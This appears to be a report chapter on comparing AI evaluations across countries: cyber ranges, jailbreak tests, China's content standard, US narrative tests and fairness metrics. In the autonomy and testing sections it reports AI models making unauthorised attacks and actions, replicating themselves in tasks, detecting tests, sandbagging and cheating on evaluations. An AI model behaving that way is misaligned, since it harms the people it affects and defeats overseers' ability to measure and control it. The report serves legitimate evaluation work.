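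Two countries can accept the same figures and still disagree about the danger. Suppose that 10 per cent of novices succeed with web search and 24 per cent with a new model. Country A objects to any model that at least doubles the success rate, and country B to any model that raises it by at least 20 percentage points. A objects to this model because the rate has more than doubled, but B does not, because the rise is only 14 points. In a second study, with more skilled volunteers and a different model, the rate rises from 35 to 60 per cent. B objects to that model because the rise is 25 points, but A does not, because the rate has less than doubled. In both studies, the model multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.8. If the testers published only that number, neither country could apply its threshold.

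### Cyber tasks and simulated networks

Cyber tests range from short puzzles to attacks on whole networks. The British institute had 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty by the time it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Testers usually report a success rate for each tier.

The AI Security Institute also converts these results into a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, for 80 per cent reliability and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported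 that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then beat that trend. These estimates depend on the token limit, as the institute has found that raising such limits changes the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve and how fast the best models appear to improve.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must plan an attack, link many steps and recover from mistakes. The British institute's range The Last Ones has about 20 machines and a built-in attack route of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Evaluators record the average step reached and the number of complete attacks. In the joint British and American test of July 2026, NIST reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two had completed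 the range in six and seven of ten attempts. The testers had disabled the American models' safeguards to measure the most they could do.

Results can also differ between versions of one model. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and a later version completed it in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. A foreign authority would need to know the model version and the number of attempts before drawing strong conclusions from either score.

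### The Zero Energy result

On 1 December 2026 the British institute published results from its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had a weak route for models to find. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had no planted route because the institute wanted to see whether a model could discover one by itself.

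| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute had expected the range to stay difficult for much longer.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test conditions. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards and internet access. The network had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. The models had no login credentials but started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold.

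A foreign authority could reasonably conclude from this that GPT-6.2 Astra can work its way through a well-designed network without human help, for less than the price of a day's expert labour, and that it does so reliably on this network. A model that succeeded only 78 per cent of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of twelve successes in a row, so the true rate is probably higher. But all twelve runs attacked the same network, so they show much less about how often the model would succeed against other companies' networks.

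The authority could not tell whether the model would have broken in from outside, because the setup error made that much easier. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in its next version. The result also does not show whether the model could avoid a security team, stay hidden or do lasting damage, or what members of the public could do with the released version, which has safeguards.

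Other results may understate what a model can do. The institute describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling" and notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A success shows that the model can do a task under the stated conditions, so it is easier to rely on than a failure, which may only show that the tester did not try hard enough.

The institute said its results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's policy. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by carrying out a new kind of attack from start to finish "against hardened targets", given only a general goal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, judged that the model could threaten real systems but found no successful attacks on "fully hardened" ones. Both evaluators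 may be right if they mean different things by "hardened". Another country that accepted both sets of data would still have to decide which kind of network its own threshold refers to.

The missing information matters more for some decisions than for others. The National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to reassess their defences, and a foreign government could give the same warning on this evidence alone. To decide whether the public version was safe enough to sell, that government would also need to know how well the safeguards work.

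### Tests of safeguards

In a safeguard test, the evaluator sends the model requests that it should refuse, often with a jailbreak, an input designed to get around the safeguards. The evaluator may then report the share of requests that the model refuses. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite this clear improvement, a determined attacker can keep trying until something works.

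The effort needed to defeat the safeguards is therefore a more useful measure. The AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart and found that, for some kinds of malicious request, its experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the later one. They still found weaknesses in every system they tested. But effort depends on the testers' skill, so another institute might get a different figure for the same model.

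The threshold is vague here too. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it doesn't set a refusal rate or a number of hours. Countries may also disagree about which requests a model should refuse. After their first joint test, the British and American institutes wrote that views of acceptable use differ between jurisdictions, including their own.

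### Autonomy and loss of control

To test for loss of control, evaluators give a model long tasks to complete by itself. Some are ordinary software jobs. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5 per cent of the British institute's software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, but by mid-2025 they completed more than 40 per cent. Other tasks are simplified versions of what a model might need to do to escape control, such as copying itself to other computers. The success rate on self-replication tasks rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

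Company thresholds for abilities such as automated AI research and self-replication are less consistent than those for weapons. METR found that automated AI research was among the dangers that company policies covered most often, but that only some policies covered self-replication. A country worried about self-replication might therefore find that a developer has set no threshold for it.

Loss of control also requires a model to act on these abilities, so evaluators test propensity, meaning how often a model does something harmful without being told to. They place it in a simulated job and count the runs in which it breaks the rules. As of December 2025, the AI Security Institute had seen no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than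 earlier OpenAI models had. By then it had also disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

The share of runs in which a model misbehaves is difficult to transfer because it depends on how tempting the testers made the scenario, whereas the length of a software task has some meaning outside the test. The EU's Code requires developers to define their risk tiers by capability first, but allows them to include propensities too.

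### The joint tests of 2024

The first two governments to share this kind of work were Britain and the United States. In November 2024 their institutes published a joint test of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had carried out before its release. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covered four subjects. The institutes discussed methods and findings, but each ran its own tests. For capabilities, they compared the model with the best of several earlier ones:

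| Subject | American test | British test |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Public multiple-choice questions; mostly below human experts | Findings withheld |
| Cyberattack | 40 public tasks; solved 32.5%, against 35% for the best earlier model | 47 public and private tasks; solved 36% at "apprentice" level, against 29% |
| Software and AI development | 9 public tasks; 57% of the best human improvement, against 48% | 14 private tasks; 66% on software, against 64%, and 47% on general reasoning, against 35% |
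| Safeguards | Public jailbreaks; usually succeeded | Public and private jailbreaks; routinely succeeded |

Neither institute tested directly for loss of control. The software tasks came closest, because a model that can improve other models might make AI development too fast for people to supervise.

The new model did worse than the best earlier one in the American cyber test and better in the British one, but each gap was a single task, too small a difference for the two governments to disagree over. In the American test, the new model solved 13 of 40 tasks (32.5 per cent) and the earlier one solved 14 (35 per cent). The new model solved five of the British institute's 14 apprentice-level tasks, and the earlier one solved four.

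The second joint test, of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, covered biology, cyberattack and software, but not safeguards. The version tested did not yet have all its protections. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that o1 solved 45 per cent of the American cyber tasks, against 35 per cent for the best earlier model. On the easiest British tasks, o1 solved 79 per cent and the best earlier model 90 per cent, and at apprentice level both solved 46 per cent. A government that saw only the American results might have thought o1 a clear advance in hacking, but the British results alone would probably not have suggested this. Specialists from the National Security Agency and CISA, two of the agencies that now set the classified American cyber threshold, also read records of the American runs and judged how realistic the tasks were.

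Both reports warned readers not to treat the results as evidence that a model was safe to release. The institutes had only a short time to test each model, and they expected users to find ways of getting better performance from it.

The two institutes kept cooperating after both changed their names. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both tested successive versions of the filters that protect its models from jailbreaks. Anthropic gave them models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so that they could separate what a model could do from what its safeguards prevented. In July 2026, the institutes published one set of scores for Kimi K3 under both names, going further than they had in 2024. But accepting those scores was easier than accepting a test that a partner ran alone, because each institute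 took part in the work and could inspect it.

### Whether the danger is the same everywhere

Countries that want to recognise each other's results have good reason to start with these harms, because a disease can cross any border and much of the world uses the same software. The ExploitBench tasks, for example, use flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. An attack that works on that engine in Nairobi will work on the same version in Seoul, whereas a test of bias may depend on local languages and laws. Cooperation also has support beyond the Network. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including researchers at Chinese companies and universities, concluded that research on managing AI risks is often in countries' mutual interest. But it recommends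 shared research, which requires less of governments than accepting one another's results.

The same ability can also do more damage in one country than in another. Kimi K3 completed one attack on The Last Ones, showing that it could sometimes defeat a small, weakly defended network. A country whose hospitals run old systems with few security staff might reasonably consider that too dangerous, while a better-defended country might not worry until a model could defeat something like Zero Energy. Better testing would not remove this disagreement, because it comes from differences in the countries' exposure.

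Secrecy is another problem, because foreign authorities will often have to rely on tests they cannot see. The British institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Canada's institute also favours withholding such material, and adds that this keeps the answers out of models' training data. A test that everyone can inspect may soon stop being useful. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on the public version of ExploitBench. On a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, it scored 39 per cent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may have been harder, or the model may have seen solutions to the old ones. Either way, the public test could no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

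Models may also detect that they are being tested. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that an agent on its research platform had identified the institute by name, despite measures to prevent this. The institute had earlier shown that models can sometimes deliberately underperform when told to. Casper and Mindermann therefore call for tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested.

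This problem affects some results more than others. A model can hide an ability, but it cannot fake breaking into a network unless it cheats. The institute found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations in July 2026, and The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was the model most likely to search the internet for solutions. Zero Energy had no internet access, so models could not cheat that way, and a foreign authority could check the logs for other kinds of cheating. A successful cyberattack with full logs is therefore among the easier results to accept from abroad. A finding that a model made no attempt to escape human control is much harder to accept, because a model that had recognised the test might behave the same way. A second country that repeated the test could be misled too.

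## How political content, social stability and bias are tested

Two governments can agree on what a model wrote and still disagree about whether it is a fault. China has the most detailed test of political content, with set numbers of questions and pass rates, while the American test of Chinese models checks for nearly the opposite fault. Part of the disagreement about bias is mathematical, because a system usually cannot satisfy every common measure of fairness at once.

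### China's content standard

China's 2023 interim measures apply to generative AI services for the public. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities, in practice before launch. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) (GB/T 45654-2025) provides test methods to support this registration. It builds on technical guidance from TC260, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) (TC260-003), which also required a security check on the supply chain for a model's hardware and software.

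The checks start with the training data. A provider must sample each source before collecting from it, and must reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". That phrase covers 29 of the standard's 31 risks. The provider samples the data again after collecting it, then filters it. People check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 per cent must be acceptable.

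To test the model itself, the provider or an outside tester needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers every language the service supports. Each of the 17 risks under socialist values and discrimination needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 risks needs at least 20. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the tester chooses the topics of the remaining 870. The tester must update the bank at least once a month. The standard does not supply the questions, so two companies with the same score may have passed tests of very different difficulty.

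Two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, test whether the model refuses only when it should. One contains questions the model must refuse. The other contains questions it must answer, on subjects such as China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. Without this second bank, a company could pass by training its model to avoid politics altogether.

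China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) argues that outsiders who look only for censorship misunderstand Chinese propaganda, whose aim is what the Party calls "guiding public opinion". The standard supports this view, because it requires models to discuss the political system, and the content test counts an answer as faulty if it harms the national image.

The tester then draws random samples from the banks:

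| Check | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions, graded by people | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Answers to risky questions, graded by software | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must answer | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

Suppose a company tests a chatbot with the smallest samples. Human graders accept 930 of its 1,000 answers (93 per cent) and software accepts 912 (91.2 per cent). The chatbot refuses 288 of the 300 forbidden questions (96 per cent), but it also refuses 18 of the 300 questions it should answer (6 per cent), three more than the limit of 15. It has to pass every check, so it fails, even though more of its answers were acceptable than the standard requires. The company would have to make the model less cautious while ensuring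 that it still refuses at least 285 of the forbidden questions.

Chance affects the result too. A model that gives acceptable answers 89 per cent of the time should fail, but it would pass a single check of 1,000 answers about one time in six.

The 90 per cent pass mark also applies to a single score that covers very different harms. If a bank has 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 450 on discrimination, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 225 discrimination questions. A model could give discriminatory answers to 90 of those, answer everything else acceptably, and pass with 91 per cent. A foreign regulator that cared about discrimination would need a separate score for those questions.

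It is hard to tell how strictly companies follow the standard. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, and the sample sizes are in an appendix of reference methods. Still, a company that has to register has good reason to follow them. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubted that regulators could enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

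### American tests of Chinese models

The American institute, then called CAISI, published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. It compared three models from DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Most of the evaluation covered capability, cost and security, but CAISI also tested whether the models repeated Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives. It used 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

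CAISI reported that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" CCP narratives as the American ones. The underlying rates were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* put DeepSeek V3.1 at 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. The gap in Chinese is large enough to matter, but the ratio alone could lead readers to think that most of the model's answers contain propaganda.

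In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI, with a larger set of questions. Each question was linked to CCP talking points, and the "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of these that the model's answers agreed with. An answer that agreed with one of four talking points, for example, would score 25 per cent. Kimi scored about 26 per cent in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, with very little agreement in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI warned against comparing these scores with the earlier DeepSeek ones, because the questions had changed.

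Reports from 2026 do not help establish a trend because they give no narrative score. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for capability and cost, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) added security and safeguards.

The criticisms concern how the institute tests narratives, but there is a reasonable case for testing them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss, and a coding benchmark would not reveal how a model describes Tiananmen Square.

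CAISI's score has a problem with construct validity. CAISI describes it as a measure of censorship, but it counts agreement, so a refusal to answer presumably doesn't add to it. Refusals are common, and *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) studied those of DeepSeek-R1 on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. A test by the German company Aleph Alpha counted refusals and evasions as faults, along with propaganda. Across its 967 topics, models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers only 17 to 41 per cent of the time, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). The questions differed from CAISI's, but much of the gap between the two testers' results probably comes from what each counted as a fault.

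The test also covers only one government's narratives. The institute used American models as the reference and published no count of how often they repeat the American government's narratives. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked a DeepSeek model and an OpenAI model 1,200 questions, each in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English, and scored the 7,200 answers for Chinese propaganda and anti-US sentiment. A model that flattered the United States would still have done well on both measures.

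*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) is more open about the standpoint of its test. Ozerov's company, Vals AI, asked Chinese and other models hundreds of questions and looked for a "pro-China lean". An answer had this lean if it agreed with official positions, sided with government authority, or described the Chinese government positively from "a Western liberal-democratic perspective". By this definition, a true statement could count as a lean if Beijing also makes it. The results were mixed. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" and cited the United Nations.

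Another difficulty is deciding whether to test the model itself or the chatbot, to which a company can add its own instructions and filters. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reported that three Chinese chatbots gave almost identical answers in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin, a consistency not seen in Kimi's scores. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, and warned that tests of the company's online service might give different results. The Chinese standard's 90 per cent rule also applies to what the model produces before any further processing. In this respect, the American and Chinese tests may be closer to each other than either is to what a user sees.

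Finally, the politicians who oversee the institute have an interest in what it finds. When Lutnick introduced the DeepSeek evaluation, he said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". A former State Department official wrote in Just Security, an online law and security journal, that the institute had tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while leaders at the Commerce Department hesitated. A foreign government that relied on the institute could not be sure of getting its results promptly, though this does not make the figures wrong.

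### Opposite verdicts on the same answer

*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a test that included a question about detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. A DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence the camps existed. A second model, which developers had derived from the first, answered that evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

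Neither government has published a verdict on these answers, but their criteria suggest what it would be:

| Answer | Chinese content test | American narrative test |
|---|---|---|
| There is no evidence of camps | Probably acceptable | Repeats a misleading narrative |
| Evidence shows that the state held Uyghurs in camps | Probably harms the national image or undermines national unity | Acceptable |
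| The model refuses to answer | Depends on which bank contains the question | Probably acceptable, since it repeats no narrative |

*DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, accuses DeepSeek of covertly shaping its answers to match propaganda "as required by Chinese law". Because the committee counts compliance with Chinese law against DeepSeek, more questions, larger samples or better graders would not bring the Chinese and US verdicts closer together.

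The evidence supports the second answer much better. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China had committed serious human rights violations against Uyghurs, including large-scale arbitrary detention. A country that wanted to know whether a model was accurate could use an American result on this question, but not on who ought to govern Taiwan, because no evidence settles that. Ozerov's test includes factual questions, questions of opinion and questions about what ought to happen. If testers reported a separate score for each kind, other countries could use the factual score and ignore the rest.

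They would still have to test the product that people use. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove official "guidance" from them, and warned that Europeans could encounter Beijing's narratives in a chatbot without knowing which model it was based on. Albergotti's example suggests that developers sometimes succeed in removing it. Because the evidence is mixed, a test result for the original model is a poor guide to any particular product built on it.

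### Two measures of fairness

In bias testing, two evaluators can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is fair.

Suppose an employer uses an AI system to choose applicants for interview. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants that the system selects. One common measure of fairness requires equal selection rates. Another requires equal error rates, meaning that the system rejects the same share of each group's qualified applicants and selects the same share of each group's unqualified applicants.

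Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A and 30 of 100 in group B are qualified, and the system selects exactly those 80. It makes no errors, so its error rates are equal for both groups. But it selects 50 per cent of A and 30 per cent of B, and dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a selection ratio of 0.6. That is well below 0.8, the level under which American employment agencies have long treated a ratio, as a rule of thumb, as a possible sign of discrimination.

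To reach a ratio of 0.8 without selecting fewer people from A, the employer would have to select 40 people from B, including ten who are not qualified. The system would then wrongly select 14 per cent of B's 70 unqualified members and none of A's. The employer could instead reject 13 qualified people from A, which would raise the ratio to 30/37, or 0.81. The system would then wrongly reject 26 per cent of A's qualified members and none of B's.

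A little algebra shows when this conflict arises. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified people the system selects, and *f* the share of unqualified people it selects. The group's selection rate is then

*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, their selection rates differ by

(*t* − *f*)(*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>).

This difference is zero only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people, or if *t* equals *f*. When *t* equals *f*, the system selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, so it is no better than choosing at random. In the example, the difference is (1 − 0)(0.5 − 0.3), or 20 percentage points.

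Errors bring in another conflict. An employer might want a selection to mean the same thing for each group, so that equal shares of the people selected from A and B turn out to be qualified. Call that share *v*. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that the quantities are tied together by the formula

*f* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*)/*v*] × *t*.

Suppose the system now selects 50 people from A, of whom 40 are qualified, and 30 from B, of whom 24 are qualified. In both groups, 80 per cent of those selected are qualified, and the system selects 80 per cent of the qualified people. But it selects 10 of A's 50 unqualified members (20 per cent) and only 6 of B's 70 (under 9 per cent), so an unqualified person in A is more than twice as likely to be selected as one in B. If *p* differs between the groups, *v* and both error rates can all be equal across them only when the system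 selects no unqualified people or no qualified people.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a related result in 2016 for systems that give people scores. Such a score cannot meet all three of these conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal shares of qualified people:

- a given score means the same chance of being qualified in both groups;
- qualified people have the same average score in both groups;
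- unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

A regulator cannot choose a measure from these theorems alone, because the choice depends partly on why fewer people in B are qualified. If the employer requires a degree that the job does not need, and B's members had less chance to go to university, then defining "qualified" by that degree is already unfair to B. If the job is flying a plane and the qualification is a pilot's licence, selecting ten people without one would make no sense.

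Countries choose differently, and so do successive governments in the same country. Under American law, an employer with a low ratio could defend itself by showing that its criteria were related to the job. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based only on unequal outcomes. Those agencies now give less weight to the ratio of 0.6, even though the system has not changed.

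### Which groups and which stereotypes

Before measuring any of this, a tester has to decide which groups to compare. Chatbots are harder to test because there is usually no list of qualified people to check their answers against, so testers often compare a chatbot's answers to two prompts that are identical except for a name, or look for stereotypes in what it writes.

| Source | Groups | What counts as bias |
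|---|---|---|
| EU law | Sex, race, ethnic or social origin, religion, political opinion, disability, age, sexual orientation and others | Worse treatment, or a neutral rule that puts a group at a disadvantage without good reason |
| Chinese standard | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, regional origin, gender, age, occupation, health and others | Discriminatory content in an answer |
| Singapore's regional exercise | Groups that matter in each participating country | Stereotypes that local participants recognise |
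| India's constitution | Religion, race, caste, sex and place of birth | Discrimination on any of these grounds |

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights supplies most of the European list, and separate directives forbid discrimination in work and other areas. European law has no general equivalent of the four-fifths rule. If a neutral-looking requirement put group B at a particular disadvantage, a court would ask whether the employer had a legitimate aim and whether the requirement was an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. A selection ratio of 0.6 could help B's members bring a case but would not decide it.

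Only the Chinese standard lists occupation and regional origin, and only the Charter lists sexual orientation. The larger difference is that the Chinese test checks each answer separately for discriminatory content, so it can miss bias that appears only when someone compares answers. Suppose a model gives one applicant seven out of ten and gives an otherwise identical applicant with a different surname five. Both answers would probably pass, because neither contains anything offensive.

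In Singapore's regional red-teaming exercise, held in late 2024, participants including specialists in language, society and culture tested four models in English and in their own languages. People from a country are more likely than foreign testers to notice faults such as an insult that depends on a local accent or a neighbourhood's reputation. However, the method does not give fault rates that can be compared between teams, because skilled teams find more faults than unskilled ones and each team attacks different stereotypes.

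Translating a bias test may not be enough to make it work in India. An American tester might change an applicant's name from Greg to Jamal to see whether a model responds to race. In India, surnames often indicate caste or religion, so the tester would need different pairs of names and would have to know what they suggest in each region. India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body, published a voluntary fairness standard in 2023. Under it, the assessor estimates the risk of bias, sets thresholds for the chosen measures, and then tests the system. Another country could adopt this procedure without accepting India's choice of groups or the assessor's thresholds.

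### What another country could reuse

A foreign authority can use the prompts, answers and measured rates from these tests, but it has much less reason to accept the verdict. For the interview system, a tester could publish how many qualified people were selected and rejected in each group, and how many unqualified people were selected and rejected. Those numbers are 50, 0, 0 and 50 for A, and 30, 0, 0 and 70 for B. Any country could then calculate its preferred measure. This would not be possible if the tester reported only that the system made no errors, or only the ratio of 0.6, because neither result can be calculated from the other.

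The rates depend partly on judgement, because somebody decided who was qualified, just as somebody at CAISI decided which statements were CCP talking points. A receiving country should therefore ask for the answers and grading rules along with the score. Qiao and colleagues want countries to coordinate their safety evaluations so that they produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". Shared answers would fit that description better than a pass mark from China or a finding of "censorship" from the United States.

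### Human rights law as a common minimum

Countries have already agreed on some of these values. The International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination binds the United States, China, India, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and every EU member state, among others. It defines racial discrimination as distinctions based on race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin that have the purpose or effect of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights. A model that consistently gives lower marks to otherwise identical job applications from one ethnic group would be treating people in a way that all these governments have promised to oppose. Countries could therefore reach the same verdict from a shared test of paired applications, at least when the difference in marks was large and consistent.

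The minimum is less useful in harder cases. The convention covers discriminatory effects but sets no selection ratio for proving them, so it cannot settle the case of the 80 qualified applicants. Its parties also disagree about which groups it protects. The UN committee that monitors the convention treats caste as a form of "descent", and India rejects that interpretation. The committee would therefore include a test of caste bias in the common minimum, but India, where the test matters most, would not.

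Political content is harder still. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek and share information of all kinds, which would favour a frank answer about the Uyghur camps. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it, and Singapore has not signed. The covenant allows restrictions necessary for national security or public order, and the Chinese government could cite both. China's standard partly agrees with the covenant, since it lists the promotion of ethnic hatred as a risk and the covenant requires states to prohibit incitement to discrimination or violence. But the United States ratified the covenant with a reservation to that requirement, because its constitution protects more speech.

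Even when both sides have joined a treaty, they may still disagree on the facts. In 2018 the committee on racial discrimination asked Chinese officials about reports that the state was holding very large numbers of Uyghurs in camps. The officials denied any arbitrary detention.

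## Whether two institutes get the same result from the same test

Two institutes can get different numbers even when they want to measure the same thing. The Network has published three joint exercises that help explain why: a pilot in November 2024, a multilingual test in 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025. It does not appear to have published another since. UK AISI's account of the July 2026 meeting in Seoul mentions new guidance but no new exercise.

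### The 2024 pilot

The American, British and Singaporean institutes began with Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they mainly wanted to learn how to test together, so they used public benchmarks that had little to do with dangerous abilities. GSM8K contains school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 contains questions about short passages, including some that the passage doesn't answer, to check whether the model makes up an answer. MMMLU tests a model in 14 languages, and only the American institute ran it.

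On the maths problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American institute scored 96.4 per cent and Singapore's scored 89.9 per cent, although they used the same eight examples. The teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and to their limits on the length of its reasoning. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent. An authority that had received only Singapore's first score could not have spotted the fault.

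The reading test produced a larger gap, and this time no institute had made a mistake. Its F1 score measures how closely the model's answers match reference answers. The American institute asked the model to reason first, spent extra time refining its instructions, and got 82.7. Singapore's institute gave basic instructions with four examples and got 77.5. The British institute gave basic instructions with no examples and got 73.3. Each score is correct for its set-up, but a country with a threshold of 80 would decide differently depending on which institute's score it used.

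In the language test, the model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the American institute supplied its examples of reasoning in English for every language, so the test may have caused some of the difference.

### How large a gap is too large

Chemistry laboratories have a standard way to judge whether two results agree. As Eurachem, a European network for analytical chemistry, explains, organisers of laboratory comparisons take the difference between a laboratory's result and a reference value, and divide it by a figure for the variation they would expect. One version, the zeta score in the statistical standard ISO 13528 from ISO (2022), divides by the combined uncertainty of the two values. For two institutes with results *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> and standard uncertainties *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub>, it is

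*ζ* = (*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>) / √(*u*<sub>1</sub>² + *u*<sub>2</sub>²).

By convention, a score between −2 and 2 means the results agree, and a score beyond 3 in either direction means the difference is probably not due to chance alone. A score between 2 and 3 in either direction is doubtful.

The American institute reported a score of 96.4 ± 0.5 on the maths test GSM8K, and the British institute reported 94.8 ± 0.6. Neither explained its ± figure. Some laboratories report the standard uncertainty, and others double it to cover about 95 per cent of cases. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the standard uncertainty of the American score is √(0.964 × 0.036 / 1319), which is 0.005, or half a percentage point. The American figure is therefore almost certainly the standard uncertainty, and the British one fits the same formula. Singapore's institute gave no uncertainty, so the table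 uses this formula to calculate the uncertainty of its scores.

| Comparison | Difference (points) | Combined uncertainty | Zeta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: US and Singapore, before the fix | 6.5 | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| Maths: US and Singapore, after the fix | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.3 |
| Maths: US and UK | 1.6 | 0.78 | 2.0 |
| Reading: US and UK | 9.4 | 0.50 | 18.8 |

The formula detects both the software fault and the difference in prompting, but does not distinguish between them. The remaining gap between the American and British maths scores is borderline.

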